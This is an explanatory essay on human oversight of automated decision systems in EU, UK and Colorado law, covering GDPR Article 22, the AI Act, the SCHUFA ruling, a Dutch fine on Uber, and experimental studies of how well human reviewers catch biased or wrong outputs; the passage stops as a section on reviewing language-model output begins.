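# Human oversight as a legal principle: duties on data, operation and output review

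## What the law means by human oversight

In law, human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system to limit the harm it does. France passed an early rule of this kind in the 1970s, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposed oversight duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them.

Such duties can apply when an employer uses software it has bought to score job applications. Suppose a woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor. The software gives her application a low score and emails her a refusal the same evening. Nobody at the company has read her CV.

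A person could have changed this outcome at three points. Months earlier, someone at the software company chose the records used to train the system. If nearly all of them described supervisors with unbroken careers, the system may have learned to mark down anyone who, like her, took two years off to care for a parent. Checking the records carefully might have revealed that. Once the system was running, someone could have checked its results each week, noticed that applicants with career gaps almost never got through, and suspended it. Finally, a recruiter could have read the application alongside the score before the refusal went out that evening, or reopened the case when she complained.

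Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the provision on deployers, gives the legal definition of a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. An employer that commissions its own scoring tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

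Most of the duties discussed here apply only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A tool that scores job applicants, for example, falls under Annex III. Annex I covers AI that is a product under EU safety legislation, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

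### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but not consistently. Engineers, for example, use "human in the loop" for both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to separate the terms by what the person's action causes. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until that person has acted on it, whereas with a human on the loop, the system acts by default and the person watches and can step in.

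The recruiter is in the loop if refusals wait until the recruiter is back from lunch, and at best on the loop if the system sends them anyway.

Requiring human approval and allowing a human veto can look very similar on a screen. On a standard scale of automation published in 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The levels are adjacent, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind, because at level 6 the action goes ahead if the human does nothing.

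Oversight also depends on whether a person can act before the output takes effect, however long the review takes. Someone who reads an employer's system logs every Friday can change how the system treats next week's applicants, but can do nothing about a refusal sent on Tuesday. If the employer holds all refusals until the Friday review, the same person can stop them.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the person exercises judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* expressly mentions it, particularly for systems that advise a human decision-maker. A recruiter who approves every low score because the software is usually right is in the loop but adds no judgment to the decision.

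### The older form: no decision by machine alone

The first laws in this area barred organisations from letting a computer decide certain matters by itself, but did not require anyone to supervise the computer.

The French version grew out of a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) recounts how legislators responding to the scandal looked beyond databases to a danger that was still mostly hypothetical. They had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and worried about a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The government's draft covered only courts and public administration, but Parliament extended it to private decisions.

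The adopted text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) became law in 1978. It prohibited using an automated profile as the *sole* basis (*seul fondement*) for any administrative or private decision that involves judging a person's behaviour. For court decisions, the legislators left out the word *seul*, so a judge could not use such a profile even as one basis among several.

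Only a few countries had comparable rules before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covered decisions that had legal or significant effects on a person and relied on data meant to evaluate them, for example their performance at work. The directive did not include the stricter French rule for courts.

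*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the European Commission's reasons for wanting such a rule. The Commission feared that powerful institutions might judge people by their "data shadow" and so deprive them of any influence on the result. It also feared that a computer's output would have an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight. This second fear, described in 1992, is of automation bias. It concerns decisions in which a human takes part, but the rule as adopted was aimed at decisions in which no human did, and that mismatch has not been fully resolved.

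The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, restates the rule in Article 22. Djeffal reports that the European Parliament's 2014 text would have widened the rule to cover profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise dropped "predominantly".

Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions to Article 22 in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Safeguards then apply, including a right to human intervention. The warehouse refusal closely resembles an example in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025),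 which gives fully automated recruiting as a case that Article 22 covers and adds that the 1995 version saw little use in practice.

### The newer form: a duty to make oversight work

By 2020 the Commission was planning rules for AI in general, including systems that only assist human decisions. Its white paper that year listed human oversight as a separate requirement, alongside training data, record-keeping and robustness. The AI Act followed in 2024.

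The Act imposes positive duties, meaning duties to do something. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This differs from a restriction. Suppose the employer reads Article 22 and has a recruiter approve every refusal, spending twelve seconds on each. The employer can argue that no refusal rests *solely* on automated processing, and if the argument succeeds, Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgment, and that such systems appear to escape the prohibition.

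When a human is involved in a decision, the applicant loses the GDPR's specific right to contest an automated decision, and perhaps also the right to an account of its logic. She may therefore be worse off on paper even if the human only clicked a button. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the ordinary right to see one's data. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of "human in the loop" as a form of reassurance, thus overstates the loss when it asks what anyone will learn about decisions that lack the GDPR's protection because they have a human in them.

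A fairly good reply is that "solely" cannot be meant literally. Bygrave pointed out that humans write every program, so on a strict reading no decision would be solely automated and the rule would never apply. Bygrave took the word to describe cases in which no person really influences the outcome. On that reading, twelve seconds and a click would probably not count as real influence.

Even so, a restriction of this type stops applying once a recruiter has some real influence on the decision. The employer then has no further duties under Article 22, even if the recruiter is untrained, does not know what the score measures, and relies on it heavily. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes. It also warns that the process becomes in effect automated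 when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

The AI Act's duties apply because the system scores job applicants, whether or not a recruiter is involved. If the recruiter cannot interpret the score, or has no authority to depart from it, the provider or the employer may be in breach even though the recruiter handled every application. This does not depend on a refused applicant objecting. Under Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer must be "systematically prepared" and in a position to intervene, and someone who only has to click "approve" need not be either.

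Baum and Laux define legal oversight as "on the loop", meaning that the overseer stands outside routine decisions. This definition fits Article 14 less well than they suggest. For remote biometric identification, the article generally forbids deployers to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes human review part of the decision. Baum and Laux allow one person to both take part in decisions and oversee them, but they think this could weaken the critical distance that oversight needs.

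The contrast between the two forms is also imperfect in the other direction. Djeffal reads Article 22 as a design obligation in its own right, because an organisation that automates a decision under one of the exceptions must build in measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. This reading seems right, but the obligation helps only people subject to decisions that count as solely automated.

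The newer form also has weaknesses. It applies only to the listed high-risk systems, whereas Article 22 can apply to any sufficiently serious decision made with personal data. "Effectively" is hard to define because, as Baum and Laux concede, nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough" against which to set a threshold.

An employer may need to satisfy both Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. If its software sends refusals by default while a well-trained supervisor monitors the results and can halt the system, that might be good oversight under Article 14. But most of the refusals would probably still be solely automated decisions, which are lawful only under one of Article 22's exceptions. Complying with the AI Act does not change this, because the Act leaves the GDPR's rules unaffected.

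### What binds today

As of December 2026, the woman in the example can rely on the GDPR but not on the AI Act's oversight duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that an EU law's "entry into force" often only starts a transition period, and that regulators can act only from its "application" date. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

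Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which includes hiring, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. These dates also apply to Articles 14 and 26.

A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, an employer could buy a scoring tool in 2026 and use it unchanged into 2028 without ever having to appoint a competent overseer. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

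Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a related duty to attend to the AI literacy of staff who operate these systems. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so they must now "support the development" of that literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Other legal orders

Outside the EU, the older form has spread furthest. Djeffal found in 2020 that Argentina, Morocco and Senegal had followed the original French approach, and that Morocco and Senegal also kept the stricter rule for courts. The modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision without having their views considered. By contrast, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated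 decisions by default, subject to safeguards such as human intervention on request, and keeps the prohibition mainly for decisions that use sensitive categories of data. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*.

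## When a decision counts as made by a person

An organisation that uses software to judge people needs to know how much a person must contribute before the law treats the result as a human decision. Under the GDPR, this can determine whether the organisation may make the decision at all. In the United Kingdom, the organisation may usually make it either way, but owes people extra safeguards if no person was meaningfully involved. A Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 instead uses a test based on whether the software influenced the decision.

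### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned.

The regulation does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. Automated processing need not involve profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate personal characteristics such as someone's reliability or performance at work. A rule that closes every account with an unpaid bill also counts.

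Most disputes concern the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, token human involvement does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Even a senior recruiter fails the last condition if they can see a score but not the CV behind it.

Legal effects are changes in someone's rights, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a state benefit. For other effects, the factors in the guidelines are how much the decision changes the person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. Losing the chance of a job qualifies, but seeing one advertisement instead of another usually does not.

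Article 22(2) has three exceptions: consent, contract and legal authorisation. Employers will find it hard to rely on consent, which must be free, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with sixty applications would struggle to justify using software on the same grounds.

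In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list the situations in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Such a decision could also count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would help the employer with sixty applications considerably. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, and Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted it as of December 2026. The new text would keep the word "solely", so adopting it would not settle what counts as human involvement.

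### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the broad method, but not the factors or their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

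The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces an automated credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a probability, and that the calculation was plainly automated profiling. The score also significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment also settled that Article 22(1) of the GDPR is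 a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody objects.

If the court had held that only the lender made the decision, a bank employee's signature could have taken the whole transaction outside Article 22. The agency would not have had to explain the logic of the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not have explained it without knowing how the agency calculated the score. The judgment avoids this by placing the duty to explain on the agency, which has the information.

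This comes close to the "solely or predominantly" test that the European Parliament wanted in 2014 but did not get. The Court reached this result by treating the decision as made earlier, before any person was involved, rather than by reading "solely" more broadly.

The Court did not set a level for "strongly", and the facts before it were easy. A lender that refuses 70% of low scorers after reading their bank statements relies on the score to some degree, but the judgment does not make clear whether that is enough. It is also unclear whether the test concerns the lender's general practice or what happened in one application. A lender might follow scores closely for small online loans but treat them as background for mortgages.

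Whether the agency has taken a decision also depends on what its customers do afterwards. The same score might be a decision when sent to one lender and only information when sent to another. To comply, the agency must find out how its customers use scores, or assume that every customer relies on them and look for an exception. The contract exception is hard to apply because the loan contract is with the lender, not the agency. The German court also doubted that Germany's statute on scoring met the conditions for a legal authorisation, and the Court of Justice left that question to it.

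The reasoning could well extend to job applications. If the company that makes the warehouse employer's software also runs it and sends the employer a finished score for each applicant, its position is much like SCHUFA's. If the employer runs the software itself, no second company is involved, and the case depends on what the recruiter contributed.

### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. This would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The largest was Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta for transferring personal data to the United States.

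The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, submitted the complaints to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled them because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

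The Dutch authority found that Uber had automated deactivations on two grounds. Its systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

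Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor guide to how many people the conduct affected.

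The parties disagree about what happened in the permanent deactivations, while their disagreement over fraud suspensions seems to be more about law. Uber's reported defence is that suspensions were short and that people reviewed the cases that went further, not that a person approved each suspension.

An earlier Dutch ruling suggests that a court will look closely at what those reviewers did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a separate case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. It held that the limited human intervention Uber described was little more than symbolic.

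Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed against the fine. No court has yet given a final ruling.

### The British wording

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based "solely" on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ...". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The British statute itself addresses token human involvement, which EU authorities had to address through guidelines.

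It does not define "meaningful", but the Secretary of State may make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. This could give organisations some certainty, though a minister could also use the power to classify a fairly cursory review as meaningful.

Article 22A does not define "decision". British courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice gave the judgment after the United Kingdom had left the EU. A British credit agency can therefore still argue that it only supplies information.

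Whether a decision counts as made by a person matters less in Britain than in the EU. A British organisation that admits to automating a decision can usually keep its system, as long as it informs people and lets them contest the result. In the EU, the same system may be unlawful. British organisations therefore have less reason to involve a clerk just to make the decision look human.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, lists the limits of human oversight as one of the problems with existing protections. The committee heard about AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that such systems are opaque and that people often do not know when an organisation has used one in a way that affects them.

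Both conclusions pose problems for a test of meaningful involvement. A manager who cannot see why the software flagged a worker has little to review, and a worker who has never heard of the software will not ask whether the review was meaningful. The committee, which published its report on 14 September 2026, wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act of 2026 applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, whether or not a person is involved. The software need only "make, guide or assist" the decision, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

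California's rules on the same technology take effect on the same day but are closer to the European model. They apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a business if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. Colorado's law may still cover a decision with such a reviewer, because software can influence even competent people.

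The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out the statutory definition of material influence. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An applicant would struggle to prove either, because the influence occurs in a recruiter's mind. The Attorney General therefore proposed a presumption that the employer would have to rebut.

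The August 2026 proposal offered two possible standards for when an output is trivial. Under the stricter one, an output counted if it had more than a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact, even if other factors mattered more. The looser one let an employer treat the output as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a hiring manager relies mainly on interviews but uses a score to decide between two close candidates. The stricter standard would cover that decision, but the looser one might not. Under both, the presumption applied if the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it.

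The October draft adopted the looser standard. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice but objected that the presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption.

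This is logically right. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the employer can show what its reviewer read much more easily than the applicant can.

The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article for recruiters, quotes the new Rule 6.2. The rule presumes influence if the software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". It no longer seems to require that the outcome agree with the score. If so, the presumption is wider than the one the Chamber attacked, because seeing the score is now enough to trigger it.

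An employer can rebut the presumption of influence by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that contradicts the output is also evidence against influence. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but evidence of the manager's review would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

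One of the two August standards listed another kind of proof, a judgment the decision-maker recorded before the output became available. That would be about the clearest evidence possible, since an output cannot influence someone who has not seen it.

Coverage has milder consequences than under Article 22. The employer may keep using the software, but must give notice that it is in use, explain its role after a rejection and, on request, arrange a human review. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney adds that the rules are adopted but not yet final. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI also suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

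### Four hard cases

The table gives the probable result for four arrangements, assuming that the decisions are in fields that Colorado's Act covers and that, except for the suspension, their effects are serious enough for the European and British rules to apply.

| Arrangement | GDPR Article 22 | UK Article 22A | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk confirms 400 account blocks a day with a click | Probably solely automated | Probably solely automated | Covered, and hard to rebut |
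| A manager sets the threshold but sees no files | Solely automated | Solely automated | Covered without any need for the presumption |
| An officer departs from the score in 1% of cases | Depends on how the officer works; the score may itself be the decision | Depends on how the officer works | Presumed covered; records may rebut this |
| A person lifts an automatic suspension after two days | Solely automated, if two days is serious enough | Solely automated, if two days is serious enough | Probably covered, if two days is serious enough |

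A clerk who handles 400 blocks in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough if the screen shows a stolen card number and the purchases someone made with it. If the screen shows only a name, a risk score and a button, the clerk cannot consider the relevant data, and the click counts as a token gesture under the EU guidelines.

An organisation will also find it hard to show that its clerk had real authority if the clerk needs a supervisor's permission to refuse a block or has never refused one. The British test probably leads to the same result. In Colorado, the presumption applies because the clerk has seen the software's classification, and 72 seconds is poor evidence of an independent review.

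If another company supplies the risk score, Article 22 might still apply even if the clerk is more careful. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, that company has itself made a decision if the clerk draws strongly on its score.

The manager who sets the threshold has more power than the clerk, and probably far more influence on how many people the software refuses. But this is power over a policy, while Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, and nobody considers any individual between the score and the refusal. If choosing the threshold counted as involvement, almost every automated system would escape the rule, since someone always chooses the settings. The British wording supports the same reading, because the manager plays no part "in the taking" of any particular decision.

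Colorado's presumption depends on someone reviewing the output, so it fits this arrangement badly. The employer gains nothing from the poor fit, because software that rejects everyone who scores below 60 plainly affects the outcome and so meets the statutory definition without the presumption.

Crenshaw wanted the Attorney General to exempt "if-then" cut-offs that people set in advance, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. The argument is reasonable for a required grade average, which an applicant can look up and dispute, and the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against influence. It is much weaker for a cut-off on the software's own score, because that score already reflects the software's judgment of the applicant.

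An officer who departs from the score in 1% of cases may be reviewing carefully or hardly at all. A perfect reviewer would have that departure rate if the score were wrong 1% of the time. If the score were wrong 10% of the time, an officer with the same rate would miss at least nine in ten errors.

The overall rate at which the officer departs from the software's recommendations can also hide whether those departures help or hurt applicants. Suppose the officer handles 10,000 loan applications, of which 500 receive a low score, and departs from the recommendation in 100 cases. If all 100 are approvals of low scorers, the officer has overturned a fifth of the refusals that the software recommended, which looks like real review. If all 100 are refusals of people with good scores, every low scorer is still refused.

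Under SCHUFA, an officer's agreement with the score in 99% of cases is some evidence that the officer draws strongly on it. The German court's finding about poor scores was similar evidence. But an officer who reads every file may usually agree with the score without relying on it much. In both the EU and Britain, the organisation would want records of what the officer read and why the officer sometimes departed from the score.

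Colorado's rule is easier to apply here. It presumes that the score influenced every decision for which the officer saw it. An officer's departure from the score helps rebut the presumption for that decision, but the lender needs evidence of independent review for the other 99%.

A person who lifts an automatic suspension after two days has reviewed a decision that had already taken effect. This review does not make the suspension a human decision. The GDPR lists human intervention among the safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, and it would make little sense if using that safeguard meant the decision had never been automated. The British phrase "in the taking of the decision" also seems to exclude someone who first becomes involved two days later.

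It is harder to say whether a two-day block is serious enough. A driver who works five days a week loses 40% of a week's income, while a customer locked out of a discount scheme for as long loses almost nothing. CNIL explains that Uber's deactivations significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money, and the Dutch authority applied this to temporary blocks as well as permanent ones. Colorado's duty to explain an adverse outcome raises a similar problem, since it covers decisions that "materially" reduce access to an opportunity or service.

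Uber's point that most fraud suspensions were brief is strongest here, because the EU guidelines treat the length of an effect as relevant. The appeal may clarify how short a loss of income must be to fall outside Article 22.

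## Why the law requires a person, and how well people perform

Under the AI Act, human oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Better together?*, a study of oversight and fairness, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note that the Act does not expressly name the protection of human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although the EU's earlier non-binding guidelines had linked the two. They find three reasons in the literature to think that oversight makes decisions fairer: people can correct bias and error, answer for a decision, and show empathy.

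Experiments can test whether people correct errors, but not whether someone ought to answer for a decision or whether people are entitled to be judged by another human being. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the software might still be needed for accountability or to meet that entitlement.

### Correcting errors and bias

The argument from error is that human review leaves fewer wrong decisions than an AI system would produce by itself. It assumes that AI systems sometimes produce wrong or discriminatory outputs, that a person checking the outputs can recognise many of these, and that the same person will leave nearly all the correct outputs unchanged.

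If an AI system is fairly accurate, how often reviewers change its correct outputs matters even more than whether they notice its mistakes, although debate usually centres on the mistakes.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Assume also that overturning an output always changes it from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

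The system alone makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 120 of them and misses 80, but also overturns 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs. That leaves 80 + 490 = 570 errors, almost three times as many as before. To reduce the number of errors, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 120 correct outputs, about 1.2% of them.

More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces errors only if

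*f* < *pc* / (1 − *p*).

If a system has a 2% error rate, even a reviewer who caught every mistake would introduce more errors than they corrected by overturning more than about 2% of the correct outputs. The table keeps the original reviewer and changes only the system.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors after review | Review helps if wrongful overturning is below |
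|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 570 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 500 | 675 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 15% |

This reviewer helps only if more than about 7.7% of the outputs are wrong. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start to do more harm than good as the system improves. The calculation is also a reason to send reviewers only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Because fraud is rare, a fraud detector may be right about 99% of customers and still be wrong about half of those it flags, so someone who checks only the flagged customers has many errors to find.

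The assumption about flipping suits yes-or-no decisions. With more than two possible answers, it overstates the benefit of review, since a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, the reviewer creates 490 errors to remove 120, so review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error was more than about four times as harmful as each new one. An employer that worries mostly about unfair refusals could let its recruiter overturn refusals but not approvals. The recruiter's mistakes would then mostly be unnecessary interviews.

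### The first doubts about the evidence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, final version 2022), Green examined 41 such policies. Green argued that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people often could not. Such a policy could then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show by experiment that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

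A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, recounted in *Humanwashing*, pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance when the AI was better than the people, and improved it when the people were better.

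This fits the table, where the same reviewer makes a poor system more accurate and a good one less accurate. But "the better of the two" is a demanding standard. A hospital that has always used unaided doctors may gain a great deal by giving them AI, even if the AI alone would do better. The meta-analysis mainly weakens the argument that the law should require review because it makes a good system more accurate.

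### Reviewing a biased system

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test human oversight of a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and then decided how much of a profitable loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

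Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias.

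The systems' influence was weak, but it still changed who was successful. Professionals working alone favoured women somewhat. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences also mattered, about equally with or without a system's advice. The professionals therefore often rejected useful advice and still failed to prevent the discrimination, which is close to the worst combination for the argument from error.

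Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a real job, and real recruiters know more than six characteristics of each applicant. However, the participants were experienced and had money at stake. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

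In an American experiment, people agreed with the machine much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Earlier raters had judged the four serious candidates about equally qualified. The simulated AI recommendations had a moderate racial bias, modelled on real systems, or an extreme one.

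Without machine recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. When the recommendations were extremely biased and the jobs were well paid, participants chose candidates from the favoured group about 90% of the time. Under some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

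The 90% and the Joint Research Centre's 55% measure different things, so the gap between the studies is smaller than it looks. Wilson's candidates were also closely matched. A participant with no reason to prefer one candidate over another loses little by letting the machine decide, and anyone who saw only that shortlist would find nothing obviously wrong with it. The bias becomes clear when someone compares many shortlists, so discrimination is a particularly hard error to catch when reviewing one case at a time.

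A fair algorithm can still lead to unfair decisions if the person using it is biased. The law professor Talia Gillis describes a formal model of this in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute. In the model, removing protected characteristics from an algorithm can fail to reduce disparities, or even increase them, when a biased person makes the final decision. Gillis concludes that regulators should test the decisions that people and software produce together. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab takes a similar view in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

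Errors can also be hard to count. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer would have to accept the software company's idea of a fair hiring decision. If the two disagree, the overseer may "correct" an output that the company considers right. The 60% and 5% in the worked example depend on somebody knowing the right answer, which may not be the case in hiring.

### Reviewing the output of language models

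*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates used in the worked example. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They had written the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They called accepting a wrong figure "undercorrection" and rejecting a right one "overcorrection".

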